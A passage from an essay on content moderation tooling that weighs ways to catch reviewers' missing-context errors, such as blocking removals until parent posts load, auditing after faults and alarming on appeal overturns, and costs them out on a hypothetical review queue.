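|---|---|---|
| "Not enough information" button | The reviewer passes the item to someone who can open the thread | She won't press it if the tool hides the gap |
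| Halt when context fails to load | The tool blocks removal of a reply until its parent appears | Real threats stay up longer |
| Renewed review after a fault | The platform reopens every decision that the fault could have affected | It needs a record of what each reviewer saw |
| Alarm on high overturn rates | Staff investigate when successful appeals exceed the normal range | It fails if appeals use the same broken tool |

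The button would work only if pressing it counted towards the reviewer's target. Otherwise she would lose money by admitting that she couldn't judge a case. The platform could also count how often reviewers press it, since a jump from 2% of items to 20% overnight would suggest a broken tool. The panel option in *Venire* is a rough equivalent, and one moderator liked that it let them act on every case in the queue, including those they were unsure about.

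Reviewers can't report missing context they don't notice, so software has to check for it. The platform's database already records that a post is a reply. If the parent post is missing from the screen, the tool can disable the "remove" button and try to load the parent again. It should do this only for rules under which the conversation can change the outcome. Reviewers don't need to see the thread before removing a video of child abuse, and a threat with a name and address should go straight to a specialist.

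*AppealMod* had smaller failures of this kind. In its pilot, 4 of 88 users received a ban notice without a reason because of a bug in a phone tool. The researchers then let such users skip the form and go directly to the moderators. During the trial, the service that hosted the form failed twice. The software notified moderators that it couldn't retrieve users' answers, then fetched them a few hours later. The moderators asked that users also be notified of such delays.

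When a platform refused to send a post that was still online, Appeals Centre Europe (2025), an outside appeal body, reviewed it through the user's link. A reviewer could likewise open the live post when her tool fails to show it. It would be more dangerous for her to copy the Centre's default decisions and leave up every post she can't see properly, because some will be real threats.

After a fault, the platform should find all removals of replies during the affected period without waiting for users to appeal, show reviewers the full conversation, and cancel any strikes or account closures that followed from mistakes. Meta did something similar when it reversed the remaining removals of the Colombian police cartoon. If the invented queue arrives daily, reviewers remove 10,570 posts from it each day. If a fifth of those are replies and the fault lasts three days, rechecking all 6,342 replies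 at 90 seconds each would take about 159 hours.

To set an alarm, the platform needs to know how often appeals normally succeed. If 15% of appeals about replies usually succeed, 200 appeals in a day should produce about 30 successes, and more than 45 would be very unlikely by chance. The count can stay normal when appeals go through the same broken tool, so the platform also needs to recheck a random sample of removals with a separate tool that shows the whole conversation.

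The Oversight Board has asked Meta for comparable checks. According to CYRILLA, it recommended in 2022 that Meta measure how accurately reviewers apply the exception for news reporting about dangerous organisations, to find systemic causes of error. The Board also wanted regular audits for system errors that accidentally prevent enforcement. In late 2024 Meta was still assessing that proposal and had no fully automated way to find such errors. An audit for wrongful removals would need to look for errors that cause enforcement instead.

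### What a longer look costs

Reading a conversation takes time. In the invented queue, reviewing 17,900 items takes about 149 hours at 30 seconds each and about 448 hours at 90 seconds each. If reviewers spend 90 seconds on only one item in five and 30 seconds on the rest, the total is about 209 hours.

To compare the benefits, suppose a longer look reduces the share of false flags that reviewers confirm from 30% to 5%. Suppose also that a good selection method finds 80% of the posts the extra context would save.

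| Who gets 90 seconds | Total hours | Wrongful removals prevented | Extra minutes for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 149 | 0 | – |
| Every item | 448 | 2,475 | 7.2 |
| One in five, chosen at random | 209 | 495 | 7.2 |
| One in five, chosen well | 209 | 1,980 | 1.8 |

Choosing well which items get more review time prevents 80% of the mistakes with 20% of the extra time. The 80% is optimistic, but a platform can easily start by giving more time to replies than to standalone spam. The model that Xenos and colleagues trained to find context-dependent comments also did better than chance.

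The extra hours this review requires can take staff away from other work. In late 2024, Meta expanded cross-check, a programme that gives some posts additional review to prevent mistaken removals. It moved regional teams to the final layer of that review, and those teams then lacked the capacity to look regularly for other people who should qualify for similar protection.

If a platform gives reviewers more time per item without hiring more people, it will remove harmful posts more slowly. With 150 hours of staff time a day, reviewers can finish the whole queue at 30 seconds an item. At 90 seconds, they finish 6,000 items and leave 11,900, including about 5,300 violations. If they spend 90 seconds on one item in five and 30 seconds on the rest, they leave about 5,000 items, including about 2,250 violations. Ranking the queue by severity would get the worst threats reviewed first, but a woman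 receiving a stream of lesser insults would have to endure them for longer. Hiding posts until someone reviews them would protect her, but it would penalise innocent users in the meantime.

More context can also expose reviewers to more distressing material. To establish that someone quoted a slur to condemn it, a reviewer may have to read a page of slurs. A tool could show the text first and blur the pictures until the reviewer needs them. Gathering context needn't increase exposure, since moderators in the Reddit trial saw five toxic appeals with the form instead of 58. But this was because the form withheld unfinished appeals, and some polite users also gave up on it.

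How much context intrudes on privacy depends on where it comes from. Reading the public comment above a reply intrudes on nobody. A user's history reveals more and can mislead. One moderator told Atreja and colleagues that if a user had been banned for a racist remark, many comments in communities known for racism counted against them. Someone who comments there to argue with racists would look just as bad. Opening private messages and files needs a much stronger justification, as the search of the San Francisco father's photographs showed. A platform can often avoid opening them by asking the user for the document or message that would settle the case.
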